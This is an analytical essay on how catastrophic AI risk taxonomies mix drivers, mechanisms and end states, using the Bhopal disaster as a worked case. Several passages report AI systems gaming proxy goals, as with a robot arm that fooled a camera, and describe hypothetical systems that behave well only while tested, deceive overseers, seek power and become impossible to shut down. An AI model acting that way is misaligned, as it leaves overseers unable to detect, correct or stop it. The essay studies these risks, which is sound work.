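# Causes, mechanisms and outcomes in catastrophic AI risk taxonomies

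## What are drivers, mechanisms and end states?

A catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes harm on a very large scale. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) loosely take this to mean something like several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global social and political order. (They use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean systems that do as well as people or better on a wide variety of cognitive tasks.) Researchers have drawn up many taxonomies of such risks, which sort them into named categories by a rule, stated or unstated. Koessler and Schuett recommend that AI developers use taxonomies to find risks they have overlooked, and as input to other techniques, such as matrices that rate each risk by likelihood and consequence.

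Lists of catastrophic AI risks can mix drivers, mechanisms and end states. A driver, such as a race between companies to release AI systems, makes a bad outcome more likely. A mechanism, such as a situation in which nobody is accountable for a harm, is part of how the outcome comes about. An end state is the bad outcome itself, such as a population that has become too dependent on machines to govern itself.

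A *driver* is a condition that makes harmful events more likely without being harm itself. Competitive pressure is the usual example. A *mechanism* is a process by which a driver or a fault leads to harm. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses the word for proxy gaming, in which an AI system pursues a measurable stand-in for its designers' goal. In 2016, for example, OpenAI researchers trained an agent on a boat-racing game that also awarded points for hitting targets, and the agent kept hitting the same three targets and never finished the race. An *end state* is the bad condition the world ends up in, such as human extinction or enfeeblement, in which people lose skills and self-government by handing ever more functions to AI.

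### The Bhopal gas disaster

The 1984 accident at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, shows all three. On the night of 2–3 December, about a tonne of water got into a storage tank holding some 41 tonnes of methyl isocyanate (MIC), a volatile and highly toxic pesticide ingredient. The plant's operator, the Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, made the MIC on site. MIC reacts violently with water, and pressure rose until a relief valve opened and a cloud of gas spread over the city. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Bhopal, along with the Ford Pinto's exploding fuel tanks and two fatal crashes of a new Boeing airliner, as a disaster to which competitive pressure contributed.

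In their account the driver is falling profit, which led the company to save on maintenance and training. This is well supported, but competition was only part of the reason the plant lost money. According to Broughton (2005), in *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath*, competition pushed the subsidiary into making its own chemical ingredients, which was more hazardous than mixing imported ones. But by 1984 the plant was running at a quarter of its capacity because crop failures and famine had left Indian farmers with little money for pesticides. An article in JPT, a journal for petroleum engineers, attributes the poor sales to economic hardship and "unexpected competition", and adds that the pesticide cost four times as much to make in Bhopal as in the United States. "Financial pressure" is therefore a better name for this driver than "competition".

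The mechanism is everything that connects the lost money to the gas cloud. *Remembering Bhopal 40 years on* (2024), a special issue of the chemical engineers' safety journal Loss Prevention Bulletin, gives the details. The plant was due to close permanently by the end of December 1984. Some maintenance workers had lost their jobs, other experienced staff had left, and operators without full training in the MIC section filled the gaps. The refrigeration that kept the MIC cool had stopped in June. From then on the temperature alarm was constantly triggered, so it could not warn anyone. The scrubber, which should have neutralised escaping gas, was idle. The flare, which should have burned the gas off, could not work because a corroded section of pipe was missing.

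Some of the steps go back years. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), the Bhopal plant saved money by using cheaper metals than Union Carbide's own standard required for some pipes and valves around the MIC tanks. Carbon steel rusts, and rust helps MIC turn into a solid that stops valves from closing properly. Operators routinely washed the solid out with water. The reliability engineer Kenneth Bloch argued in 2016 that they were cleaning a leaking valve directly above the tank when the water ran in through a second leaking valve.

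Not everyone accepts that version. Consultants for Union Carbide concluded that one person had sabotaged the tank, while an Indian government investigation blamed corporate negligence. Both sides agreed that water had reacted with the MIC and the refrigeration, alarms, scrubber and flare were not working. If there was a saboteur, financial pressure would explain why the safeguards failed but not why the water was there. Fiona Macleod, a professor of process safety who reviews the theories in the Loss Prevention Bulletin, finds Bloch's explanation convincing and dismisses the sabotage theory.

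The end state was death and illness on a scale that people still dispute. Broughton puts immediate deaths at about 3,800 and cites reports of 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths over the next two decades. The Indian government counts 15,248 killed and 554,895 injured. Forty years later, the abandoned site was still polluting the groundwater.

### The vocabulary of risk analysis

Engineers had their own terms for such cases long before anyone applied them to AI. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, brought several of them together for AI researchers. A *hazard* is a source of danger with the potential to harm, whether or not harm follows. *Exposure* is the extent to which people, property or systems are open to the hazard. *Vulnerability* is their susceptibility to its damaging effects, or anything that increases that susceptibility. A *failure mode* is a particular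 way in which a system might fail. Hendrycks and Mazeika combine the first three in what they call a notional equation:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

"Hazard" here stands for how severe and common the hazard is, and the multiplication sign means only that the factors interact. The equation isn't meant for calculating a numerical result. It is useful because it shows different ways to reduce the same risk. In their example, a chemical plant can switch to less dangerous chemicals (less hazard), move away from populated areas (less exposure) or give its workers protective clothing (less vulnerability).

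The Bhopal disaster combined hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The hazard was a large store of methyl isocyanate (MIC). *The export of hazardous industries in 2015* reports that big German and Japanese chemical companies refused to keep MIC in large tanks. Exposure was high because the plant, on a site zoned for light industry and commerce, stood right beside a poor settlement, where most of the immediate deaths occurred. People were vulnerable because the plant's safeguards were idle and the city was asleep when the public alarm sounded and then stopped.

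Hendrycks and Mazeika also give a longer version of the equation, which divides the product by the ability to cope with or recover from an accident. Bhopal had four major hospitals, but it had too few doctors and beds and no emergency system for mass casualties, and the gas was not identified at first. If people lose control of a powerful AI system, their ability to cope may be zero, and Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that the risk is then limitless. If the equation were used for calculation, every existential risk (one that permanently curtails humanity's potential) would be infinite and none could be ranked above another, which is a good reason to treat the equation as a checklist.

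The risk equation has no separate term for drivers. Financial pressure at Bhopal affected several of the equation's factors at once, because it led the plant to make methyl isocyanate on site and let safeguards lapse. Hendrycks and Mazeika treat competition and productivity pressures separately, as contributing factors that lead teams to cut corners on safety. But they define a "systemic hazard" as one that comes from social factors such as management and safety culture, so some drivers could also count as hazards.

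The international risk management standard ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. *Risk sources*, as Koessler and Schuett summarise the standard, are the causes of risks, alone or in combination. An *event* is an occurrence or a change in circumstances, and a *consequence* is the event's effect on the objectives. Leone de Castris, in *Developing a taxonomy of AI risks for organisations*, contrasts this definition of risk with the one in product safety standards and the EU's AI Act, where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The choice of definition matters because an organisation's objectives may cover only its own interests, in which case it would record a disaster as financial, legal and reputational damage to itself.

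Applied to Bhopal, the vocabularies line up roughly like this:

| At Bhopal | Driver, mechanism or end state | Hendrycks and Mazeika | ISO 31000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling profits, planned closure | Driver | Contributing factor | Risk source |
| Tonnes of MIC in one tank | None of the three | Hazard | Risk source |
| Idle scrubber, broken flare | Mechanism | Vulnerability | Risk source |
| Runaway reaction and gas leak | Mechanism | Failure mode | Event |
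| Deaths, injuries, polluted ground | End state | Harm | Consequence |

Writers on AI do not use the word "hazard" consistently. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) follow systems safety and use it only for conditions that can lead to a loss that has not yet happened. Leone de Castris lists "damage to property" and "damage to health and safety" as hazards, although both are losses under the systems safety definition. Two people can therefore agree that a taxonomy lists hazards but expect it to contain different things.

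### What a taxonomy can sort by

The same event can go under different headings, depending on how a taxonomy is organised. Hendrycks and colleagues sort by cause. Their four categories are malicious use, AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs, which they match respectively to causes that are intentional, structural, accidental and internal to the AI system. Bhopal would go with other disasters that grew out of commercial pressure. Sorting by cause suits legislators, regulators and others who can change the conditions in which companies work. Kroll and colleagues also sort by what comes before a disaster, but they look inside the organisation. Their headings include "permanent rush cultures" and "no bad news", the habit of hiding problems from management. A safety manager could check for these long before a leak.

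Sorting by process would put Bhopal with other runaway reactions. This grouping is mostly useful to engineers, who need to know which step to interrupt and what barrier would stop it. Sorting by outcome would put Bhopal with other mass poisonings, whatever caused them. Hospitals and emergency planners need this grouping because they have to treat the injured before anyone knows the cause.

A taxonomy can also sort harms by who is accountable. Bhopal would then be classed as either one saboteur's crime or a company's negligence, depending on how the water got into the tank, even though the gas and the victims are the same in both cases. Courts and compensation funds work with such categories. Some AI risks are hard to place this way because many actors contribute to the harm and no single one is uniquely accountable, a situation called diffusion of responsibility.

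Hanley's *What Caused the Bhopal Gas Tragedy?* (2021) argues that the importance of a cause depends on what one wants to do with the explanation. Investigators traced the leak to a worker who had not inserted a device to keep water out of the tanks, and to a leaking valve. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson gives more weight to conditions at the plant, such as the safety devices that managers had switched off to save money. Hanley accepts all of these as real causes. But the worker's mistake led to disaster only because many other things were wrong at that moment, while the poor operating conditions would have made a disaster likely after many different mistakes. The conditions are therefore the more important cause for someone who wants to prevent the next accident. This is a reason to sort risks by driver when the aim is prevention, but not when the aim is to count the dead or assign blame.

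### The same thing under two labels

Whether something is a driver or an end state also depends on where the analysis starts and stops. Safety engineers' diagrams of the Bhopal disaster show the gas release as the final effect, but for a doctor in the city it was the beginning of the emergency. Koessler and Schuett note that a risk source may have its own sources, so it often makes sense to assess it as an intermediate risk. They use "risk" for both intermediate and final risks, and say so explicitly when they mean only one.

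Enfeeblement is the clearest AI example of something that can be both an end state and a driver. Hendrycks and colleagues first describe it as a result. Companies replace workers with AI to keep up with competitors, people have fewer reasons to learn skills, and eventually humanity depends completely on AI and is no longer in effective control. They call this an existential risk in its own right, which makes it an end state. In one of the fictional scenarios in the same work, dependence comes before the catastrophe. A company deploys an AI system that has learned to behave well only while people are testing it. Once so many people rely on the system that shutting it down would be extremely disruptive, it starts to pursue its own goals, and stopping it becomes difficult or impossible. The scenario does not use the word "enfeeblement", and a society can depend on a machine without having lost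 all its skills. But a society that had lost them would find it harder to switch the system off, so enfeeblement would also be a driver of a later loss of control.

Sorting risks by cause, process or outcome therefore requires deciding what counts as the final outcome, and list-makers can reasonably disagree about that. A *mixed list* leaves the decision open and puts drivers, mechanisms and end states at the same level. This may do no harm if the list is only an inventory of things to worry about, but three problems could arise from how people use it next.

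Listing drivers, mechanisms and end states as separate entries in one taxonomy can cause three problems. First, if somebody gives each entry a probability and adds the probabilities up, a catastrophe in which a race leads to a loss of control may be double-counted, once under the race and once under the loss of control. Second, ranking a driver against an end state compares a cause with its own possible effect, and money or attention may go to whichever sounds worse. Third, readers may judge each driver and mechanism tolerable on its own and overlook compound slow failure, a catastrophe that builds up gradually as several of them reinforce one another.

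## What did the Center for AI Safety's lists put side by side?

The Center for AI Safety is a nonprofit research organisation in San Francisco, directed by the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks. Its best-known account of AI risk has four categories, but it first used a list of eight items from a 2022 university paper, the same one that contains the risk equation. Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote the list while they were at the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of Illinois. They call the items "speculative hazards and failure modes" that contribute to existential risk from future AI systems. The labels below are based on their description of each item as well as its name.

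| Item | What it means | Label | Disputable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | People turn AI to destructive ends | Driver | Yes: possessing weapons is a condition, but using them is a process |
| Enfeeblement | People hand over so much to machines that they lose know-how and self-government | End state | Yes: it also makes a later loss of control harder to reverse |
| Eroded epistemics | Misinformation and manipulative AI make humanity less rational | Driver | Yes: a society that cannot agree on facts is also a bad condition in itself |
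| Proxy misspecification | An AI system pursues a flawed stand-in for what people want | Mechanism | Yes: the flawed goal is a fault, and pursuing it is the mechanism |
| Value lock-in | A powerful group's values become permanent | End state | No |
| Emergent functionality | Abilities or goals appear that nobody planned | Mechanism | Yes: it makes loss of control more likely, as a driver does |
| Deception | An AI system misleads people because that helps it reach its goals | Mechanism | No |
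| Power-seeking | An AI system gathers power because power helps with most goals | Mechanism | No |

The list's heading names both hazards and failure modes, but Hendrycks and Mazeika don't say which items are which. Value lock-in is the easiest to classify, as an outcome, because they describe it in almost the same words they use to define existential risk. Weaponization is harder. They call it a possible "on-ramp" to other existential risks, which makes it a driver, but their examples include both a condition, superpowers refusing to ban autonomous weapons, and a process, an automated retaliation system starting a major war by accident.

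Competition appears within the item descriptions, which say that nations may find it hard not to build AI weapons when a rival could gain an advantage, and that organisations may cede control to AI systems to keep up. Neither competition nor diffusion of responsibility is one of the eight items, so the list does not put an AI race next to the enfeeblement that a race may cause.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also wrote a questionnaire to help researchers work out how their projects affect existential risk. One question asks which hazards, vulnerabilities or failure modes a project directly affects, and its suggested answers include enfeeblement, value lock-in and deceptive AI. The next asks about "diffuse" contributing factors, such as competition pressures, safety culture, audits and regulations. So in 2022 they separated background conditions from the other items, but did not separate mechanisms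 from end states.

They also had a reason to be wary of a stricter order. They argue that older methods of hazard analysis trace a failure back to one root cause and miss feedback loops and causes that work together. A scheme that runs from driver to mechanism to end state can mislead in the same way if people read it as a single chain. But they do not use this argument to defend the eight-item list.

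The list was meant for technical researchers, and an appendix matches each item with research that might help. The match is close for proxy misspecification, where better anomaly detection could show that a system is gaming its goal. For enfeeblement, the appendix suggests research on clarifying human values, on moral decision-making by AI systems and on making those systems averse to power. None of this addresses the paper's explanation for enfeeblement, that organisations hand over control to AI systems to keep up. The paper's scope probably explains the gap, since its discussion of weaponization notes that policy could help but leaves it out as beyond that scope.

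### The eight items reach the public

In 2023 the Center put the list on its website as eight examples of AI risk and gave some items plainer names. "Eroded epistemics" became "misinformation", "proxy misspecification" became "proxy gaming" and "emergent functionality" became "emergent goals". On 30 May that year it published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it.

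BBC News illustrated its report on the statement with four scenarios from the website: weaponised AI, misinformation that destabilises society, power concentrated in ever fewer hands, and enfeeblement. The scenario about concentrated power came from the text on value lock-in. By the labels above, the BBC chose the two drivers and two end states and left out all four mechanisms. The scenarios therefore did not show how an AI system might escape human control, the part of the argument a layperson is least likely to guess.

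By the end of 2025, the Center for AI Safety had replaced the eight examples on its website with the four categories from *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*.

### The four categories

Hendrycks and Mazeika published the *Overview* in June 2023 with Thomas Woodside, a colleague at the Center. Competition and poor safety culture, which had been contributing factors in the 2022 arrangement, became the basis of two top-level categories, AI race and organisational risks. Most of the old items moved down a level. Deception, power-seeking and proxy gaming went under rogue AIs. Eroded epistemics became "persuasive AIs" under malicious use, and value lock-in became part of "concentration of power" in the same category. The *Overview* split weaponization between malicious use and the military race, depending on who uses the weapons.

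For the four kinds of cause behind these categories (intentional, environmental or structural, accidental and internal), Hendrycks and colleagues cite the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, asks how an AI system came to be dangerous. He sorts the answers by timing, before or after deployment, and by four causes:

- *On purpose*: somebody builds a dangerous system, such as a military robot, or corrupts a safe one.
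- *By mistake*: the designers leave a bug in the code or give the system a goal that does not match human values.
- *Environment*: the danger comes from the system's surroundings.
- *Independently*: the system improves itself and develops goals of its own.

The *Overview* drops the timing and keeps four causes, but changes what they contain. The biggest change is to "environment". Yampolskiy's examples of that cause are an AI system that scientists extract from an extraterrestrial radio signal, and a cosmic ray that flips the one bit responsible for a system's friendly behaviour. He does not include competition between companies or countries under it, and he mentions technological unemployment only in his conclusion, as a mild type of danger. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore added the idea that a race is a separate kind of cause, and citing Yampolskiy does little to support it.

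Other risks also moved to different categories. Yampolskiy lists misaligned goals, self-preservation and the drive to acquire resources under mistakes, because a designer got something wrong. The *Overview* puts proxy gaming and power-seeking under rogue AIs, a category whose cause is supposed to be internal. Yampolskiy reserves "internal" for changes a system makes to itself. Either choice is reasonable, because a badly chosen goal is both a designer's error and a property of the finished system. Yampolskiy concedes that most of the problems fit several of his categories, and says he put each one where it was most likely to occur. MIT researchers also started from his matrix when they built a taxonomy of causes for *The AI risk repository* (2024).

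The top level of the *Overview* does sort risks consistently, by whether the trouble starts with a person's intention, with competition, inside an organisation or inside the AI system. But a catastrophe can start in several of these places, so the sorting takes judgement, as two of the *Overview*'s fictional stories show. In the bioterrorism story, a start-up gives approved researchers access to a biological design model, the model leaks, and extremists use it to make a virus that kills millions. In the story about weak safety culture, a company ignores its chief risk officer and releases a powerful system, and terrorists use it to steal nuclear and biological secrets. In both, a developer fails to keep a dangerous system away from people who want to cause harm, but the *Overview* uses the first story to illustrate malicious use and the second to illustrate organisational risks.

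Organisational risks and the AI race are also hard to separate. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that accidents can happen without competition, citing Chernobyl, the Challenger space shuttle, which exploded when the space race had largely faded, and a Soviet military laboratory that accidentally released anthrax in 1979, causing at least 66 deaths. They put Bhopal under the AI race, although neglected maintenance and training are organisational failures too. Even in the story about weak safety culture, one executive defends the company's precautions by pointing out that competitors have done much less.

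Hendrycks and colleagues call the four categories "risk sources" in the introduction and "proximate causes" in the conclusion. At the start of the chapter on rogue AIs, they call the other three "hazards". "Proximate cause" fits worst because it normally means the cause closest to the harm. That describes a terrorist releasing a virus, but a race between companies is usually several steps removed from any deaths.

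### One level down

The mixing is clearer in the subheadings. The table covers all of them except the ones that introduce policy suggestions.

| Category | Subheading | Label | Disputable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Bioterrorism | Mechanism | Yes: an attack is also harm as soon as people fall ill |
| | Unleashing AI agents | Mechanism | No |
| | Persuasive AIs | Driver | Yes: the loss of a shared reality could be an end state |
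| | Concentration of power | End state | Yes: it is also a step towards permanent dictatorship |
| AI race | Military AI arms race | Driver | No |
| | Lethal autonomous weapons | Driver | No |
| | Cyberwarfare | Mechanism | Yes: it does damage directly but also makes war more likely |
| | Automated warfare | Mechanism | No |
| | Actors may risk extinction over individual defeat | Mechanism | Yes: the rivalry behind the choice is a driver |
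| | Corporate AI race | Driver | No |
| | Economic competition undercuts safety | Mechanism | Yes: the heading names a driver and its effect |
| | Automated economy | Driver | Yes: the text under it ends in enfeeblement, an end state |
| | Evolutionary pressures | Mechanism | Yes: the authors treat them as a general form of competition |
| Organisational risks | Accidents are hard to avoid | Driver | Yes: complexity is a driver, but an accident is a mechanism |
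| | Organisational factors can reduce the chances of catastrophe | Driver | Yes: the heading names a safeguard, and its absence is the driver |
| Rogue AIs | Proxy gaming | Mechanism | No |
| | Goal drift | Mechanism | No |
| | Power-seeking | Mechanism | No |
| | Deception | Mechanism | No |

Only one of the nineteen subheadings names an end state. The subheadings mostly mix drivers and mechanisms, and another reader could classify about half of them differently.

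Malicious use is the most mixed category. Its subheadings put bioterrorism, an attack that could kill millions within months, on the same level as concentration of power, a condition that could last for centuries. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that the first could lead to the second, because governments that fear terrorists might introduce mass surveillance, keep AI in the hands of a trusted few, and end up as entrenched totalitarian regimes.

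Some of what they describe under concentration of power isn't malicious. They imagine advanced AI systems trained in the 1960s, which would have absorbed moral views that many people then accepted. Today's developers could likewise lock in moral mistakes without knowing it. That is an accident in the scheme's own terms, but they list it under an intentional cause.

In the section on the military race, Hendrycks and colleagues write that lethal autonomous weapons are not necessarily a catastrophe in themselves, but could lead to malicious use, accidents, loss of control or war. One subheading under the AI race therefore leads to all three other categories. For automated warfare, they instead describe a process from start to finish. A system mistakenly detects an attack and retaliates, the other side's systems respond, and the war is over before people understand how it began. Their precedent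 is the 2010 Flash Crash, in which trading algorithms reacted to one another and a trillion dollars of share value disappeared within minutes. Unlike a country after a nuclear exchange, the market soon recovered.

The section on rogue AIs is the most uniform. Hendrycks and colleagues introduce its contents as "speculative technical mechanisms", and all four subheadings are mechanisms. They also call the section the most speculative in the *Overview*. One of the mechanisms is goal drift, a change in what a system pursues. Some people who first want money for what it buys come to want it for its own sake. An AI system that learns from rewards might similarly begin to value something that merely tended to accompany success. The argument relies on this analogy with human psychology. Deception, another of the four, has better support. Researchers trained a robot arm to grasp a ball and judged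 its success through a camera. The arm learned to put its hand between the lens and the ball so that it only appeared to grasp it.

These four mechanisms could all contribute to a single catastrophe. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a system with an unintended goal need not be a problem as long as people have enough power to stop it. Proxy gaming or goal drift can give a system the wrong goal, power-seeking can take away people's ability to stop it, and deception can keep them from noticing in time.

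### How enfeeblement comes about

Mass unemployment and enfeeblement have no subheadings of their own. Both appear under "automated economy", inside the corporate AI race. The argument there goes roughly like this:

1. Companies that replace workers with AI gain an advantage. Those that refuse lose out, as a clothing company with hand looms would against one with industrial looms.
2. AI agents that can do everything a person can do, work around the clock and exist in many copies could put most people out of work. People would then depend on whoever owns the systems.
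3. AI could also automate AI research. Ten thousand copies of a world-class researcher, each working a hundred times as fast as a human, might make decades of progress in a few months.
4. Suppose that society provides for the unemployed. Its problems still become more complex and fast-moving, and people hand more and more functions to AI because it is convenient.
5. The added complexity may leave only one feasible response, which is to rely on AI even more.
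6. AI ends up doing nearly all intellectual work and eventually physical work too, so people have little reason to learn anything.
7. People lose their know-how and their understanding of how civilisation works, and cannot do without AI.

Enfeeblement itself comes in the last four steps. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that it would probably happen gradually, not through a violent takeover by machines. They offer no measurements for it, but cite a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and draw a comparison with the film *WALL-E*, in which people have become helpless passengers on a spaceship that robots run.

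Competition matters most in the first step. From the fourth step on, the motive is convenience, so the rest of the sequence could happen even in a world with only one AI company. This makes it harder to justify placing enfeeblement under the AI race. The safety regulation and international coordination that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend to counter the race might slow the growing dependence on AI without stopping it. The 2022 version fits the category better because organisations in it hand over control to keep up with competitors.

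They tell a similar story as fiction, which continues past enfeeblement. AI systems begin by drafting emails and, under competitive pressure, take over whole companies. People lose even their social skills, because they never have to compromise with AI companions. Some people want AI systems to have rights, which makes the systems harder to turn off. When the systems start to do harm, deactivating them is nearly impossible. In an appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues say directly that people who no longer have the skills to take tasks back may find it impossible to shut AI down.

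The Center for AI Safety shortened all this for its website, where it says that businesses will probably replace more kinds of labour with AI, which may cause mass unemployment, and that automating major parts of society risks enfeeblement "as we cede control of civilization to AI". The website version keeps the start and the end but omits the feedback between complexity and dependence in the fourth and fifth steps. Without it, readers may wonder why people would not stop delegating when they noticed the problem.

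### The textbook chapter

The *Overview* became the first chapter of Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, which circulated in 2024 and has a 2025 imprint. The chapter keeps the four categories, the four kinds of cause and the reference to Yampolskiy. It also keeps the main subheadings, so concentration of power still follows bioterrorism. It leaves out the sections of policy suggestions, and the book covers governance later.

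The book adds a link between each category and a field of study. Malicious use corresponds loosely to the chapter on governance, the AI race to collective action problems, organisational risks to safety engineering, and rogue AIs to the safety of single AI systems. These links are a good argument for sorting by cause, because each cause calls for different expertise. A student who wants to understand races needs game theory, which would be of little help with a model that games its training goal. Hendrycks warns that the match is imperfect because many risks cut across the categories. Enfeeblement is one example, since competition explains why companies automate but not why people stop learning.

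On the book's website, Hendrycks calls the subheadings under each category "specific hazards", a phrase the abstract of the *Overview* also uses. The 2022 sense of "hazard" fits autonomous weapons, but it fits concentration of power poorly because that, in its extreme form, is the harm itself.

### What the authors claimed

Neither list gives probabilities for its items, and none of the authors suggests adding any up. Hendrycks and Mazeika call their eight items speculative and offer them to researchers who want to know what their work might prevent. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote the *Overview* for a wide audience and say they simplified the style. They introduce the four categories to "help orient the discussion" and describe them as sources of risk that warrant intervention. They also include a short section on how the four interact, and say in passing that failure to stop AI races would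 be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe.

They never claim that the categories are exclusive or complete, and Hendrycks says that the textbook chapter is not exhaustive. The stories that Hendrycks and colleagues tell show that their four causes of AI risk overlap. Only the word "decompose", which they use for dividing the risks into these causes, suggests a whole cut into separate parts.

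They do say that some of the catastrophes they outline are more likely than others and that some are "mutually incompatible". They justify listing them all on the risk management principle that it is better to ask what could go wrong than to wait until it does. They give no examples of incompatible catastrophes, but if an engineered virus killed everyone, for instance, nobody would be left to become enfeebled. Similarly, if a human dictatorship kept control of its AI systems forever, AI systems could not displace humanity.

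End states can be incompatible in this way, but drivers and mechanisms can usually occur together. For example, an AI race, a careless company and a deceptive system could all contribute to the same disaster. The *Overview* does not say which of its catastrophes exclude one another, and its headings are little help because they mostly name things that can happen together.

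## How did the TASRA taxonomy treat diffuse responsibility?

In June 2023, the same month the *Overview* came out, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, two computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, published *TASRA*, a "taxonomy and analysis of societal-scale risks from AI". It has a category for diffusion of responsibility but none for AI races. Critch and Russell (2023) sort harms by who was accountable for the technology, whether those people acted as one, and whether they meant to do harm. A harm is "societal-scale" if it damages a whole society or something the society depends on, such as the financial system, or if enough individuals suffer it.

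### Five questions, six types

The taxonomy is a decision tree of five yes-or-no questions. It starts from the condition that AI technology has caused harm on a societal scale.

1. Does one unified group, for example a company or an army, bear the main responsibility for creating the technology? If not, the harm is a case of *diffusion of responsibility*.
2. Do the creators expect a major impact on society? If not, the impact is *bigger than expected*.
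3. Do they expect a substantial risk to society? If not, the impact is *worse than expected*.
4. Do they want the technology to hurt anyone? If not, the type is *willful indifference*: they saw the risk and accepted it for the sake of something else, such as profit.
5. Do they act for a government? If not, the type is *criminal weaponization*. If they do, it is *state weaponization*.

Every "no" leads to a type and every "yes" to the next question, until the last question, where both answers lead to a type. Every harm therefore falls under some type. Critch and Russell say that Yampolskiy's classification leaves cases out because it assumes that an AI system's creators share a single intention.

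TASRA compares its tree with fault tree analysis, which safety engineers use to check that they have covered every way a system can fail. The root of a fault tree is the condition to avoid, and each branch tests something, such as whether a subsystem works. If the branches at every point cover all the possibilities, so do the endpoints. But engineers' fault trees usually include "and" gates, which show that an accident needed several failures at once, as Bhopal needed both water in the tank and idle safeguards. The TASRA tree has no such gates, so it gives each harm one type however many things went wrong.

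Critch and Russell warn that an exhaustive taxonomy can still be useless. For example, sorting harms by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would cover every case but provide no insight. They consider a taxonomy useful only if it reveals new risks or points to helpful interventions. When Critch announced the work on the forum LessWrong, in a post also called *TASRA*, he hoped the taxonomy would persuade people outside the forum that logically exhaustive arguments are a good way to identify risks.

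The types suggest different interventions. All but one of the examples in this table come from short fictional stories or hypothetical cases about a single product or institution.

| Type | Example | How it ends | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | Employers and police all use a free program that predicts arrests | Innocent people cannot get jobs, and some turn to theft | Regulators who can see how algorithms interact worldwide |
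| Bigger than expected | An advice chatbot spreads through whole groups of friends | Many young people leave jobs and college together | Limits on a system's impact, and designs that allow for the number of copies |
| Worse than expected | An email assistant learns that nervous users accept more of its suggestions | Large numbers of people stop trusting one another | Systems that learn what users want instead of maximising use |
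| Willful indifference | A company's software makes users cause each other problems that only its products solve | The company keeps growing and harming its users | Industry standards, and systems that auditors can understand |
| Criminal weaponization | Someone makes delivery drones carry explosives | Not described | Scrambled code, so that nobody can remove the safety checks |
| State weaponization | Armies go from fighting each other's drones to killing people with them | Mass killing and widespread fear | AI tools for negotiating treaties and sharing control |

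TASRA sorts all six types by accountability, so its top level does not mix different kinds of category, unlike the 2022 list, which put value lock-in beside deception. TASRA has no category for end states. The root of the tree refers only to harm in general, and only the stories distinguish widespread distrust from human extinction. A reader who wants to know which of the six types could end in extinction has to work it out separately.

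### The Production Web

TASRA's most elaborate story is about diffusion of responsibility. Critch first told it in 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. The 2023 version goes roughly like this.

Several technology companies sell "management assistant" software that recommends profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all their work, including managing their staff. One company adds a version that does engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots can do almost any job faster and more cheaply than people. Most people who lose their jobs get generous payoffs, and life improves in almost every country. Companies that insist on keeping human workers cannot match their competitors' prices and close.

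Automated companies in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing then begin to trade mainly with one another, forming a "production web" that eventually needs nothing from outside companies. Auditors cannot follow what the companies do, and even company boards are unsure whether the companies still serve people. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people rely on the companies for basic needs and cannot stop them. Production uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. At best, people shut the web down and face decades of hardship and possibly famine. At worst, they go to war with the companies or die out before they can organise a defence.

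Critch and Russell break the story down into four steps:

1. AI spreads while it is useful to the people who adopt it. This is a starting condition.
2. People gradually hand over control because competition rewards companies that automate their own work and deal with other automated companies. Competition is the driver and the handover is a mechanism.
3. People cannot agree on when, or by how much, to slow down or stop. This is also a mechanism.
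4. Once the automated companies form a closed loop, neither producing nor selling gives them a reason to protect people, and they eventually do harm. The closed loop is the last mechanism before the harm.

The four steps don't name the end state, which in the story is the loss of the ability to shut the system down. Critch and Russell return to this loss when they recommend that an oversight body check whether humanity can still stop or redirect the "algorithmic economy". Even this label is open to dispute, because in the best case a shutdown is still possible, though it would do terrible harm, and the ruined farmland and water are worse than the loss of control that leads to them. Critch and Russell also compare people with ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else and end up guarding the trees. This is close to enfeeblement, which the taxonomy's tree also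 leaves out.

The 2021 post explains why competition matters more in the story than any particular company. In one version software replaces managers first, in another it replaces engineers first, and in a third banks automate themselves to avoid losing business to digital currencies. The outcome is the same each time, because competition keeps removing whoever is slower. Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that tends to run its course whoever or whatever carries out each step. He gives two explanations of the resulting extinction, which he considers compatible. One is that many agents each played a part and none was mainly responsible, and the other is that competitive pressure gradually pushed humans out. The first suggests making every agent care about human survival, and the second suggests reducing the pressure.

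The story is fictional, and Critch and Russell support it with analogies. Oil and tobacco companies, for example, have interfered with regulation for years, although people ran those companies and benefited from them. But an AI manager that really served its shareholders would not use up their drinking water, so the trouble may simply be badly designed products, and "worse than expected" might then be the better type. A defender could reply that each system does what its own board asked, which is to keep up with competitors, and that only an agreement among the boards would help. The 2023 version fits both readings, since the companies' objectives are opaque networks trained to imitate human business leaders.

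### A category for cases without a creator

Critch and Russell call diffusion of responsibility a hedge. The other five types depend on what the creators expected or intended, and those questions have no answer when many companies build many systems for different purposes. Without the hedge, the Production Web scenario would not fit any type in the taxonomy. Diffusion of responsibility also leads to a remedy that the other types don't suggest, which is to monitor how algorithms interact across the whole economy, because the harm may not be noticeable to any single company.

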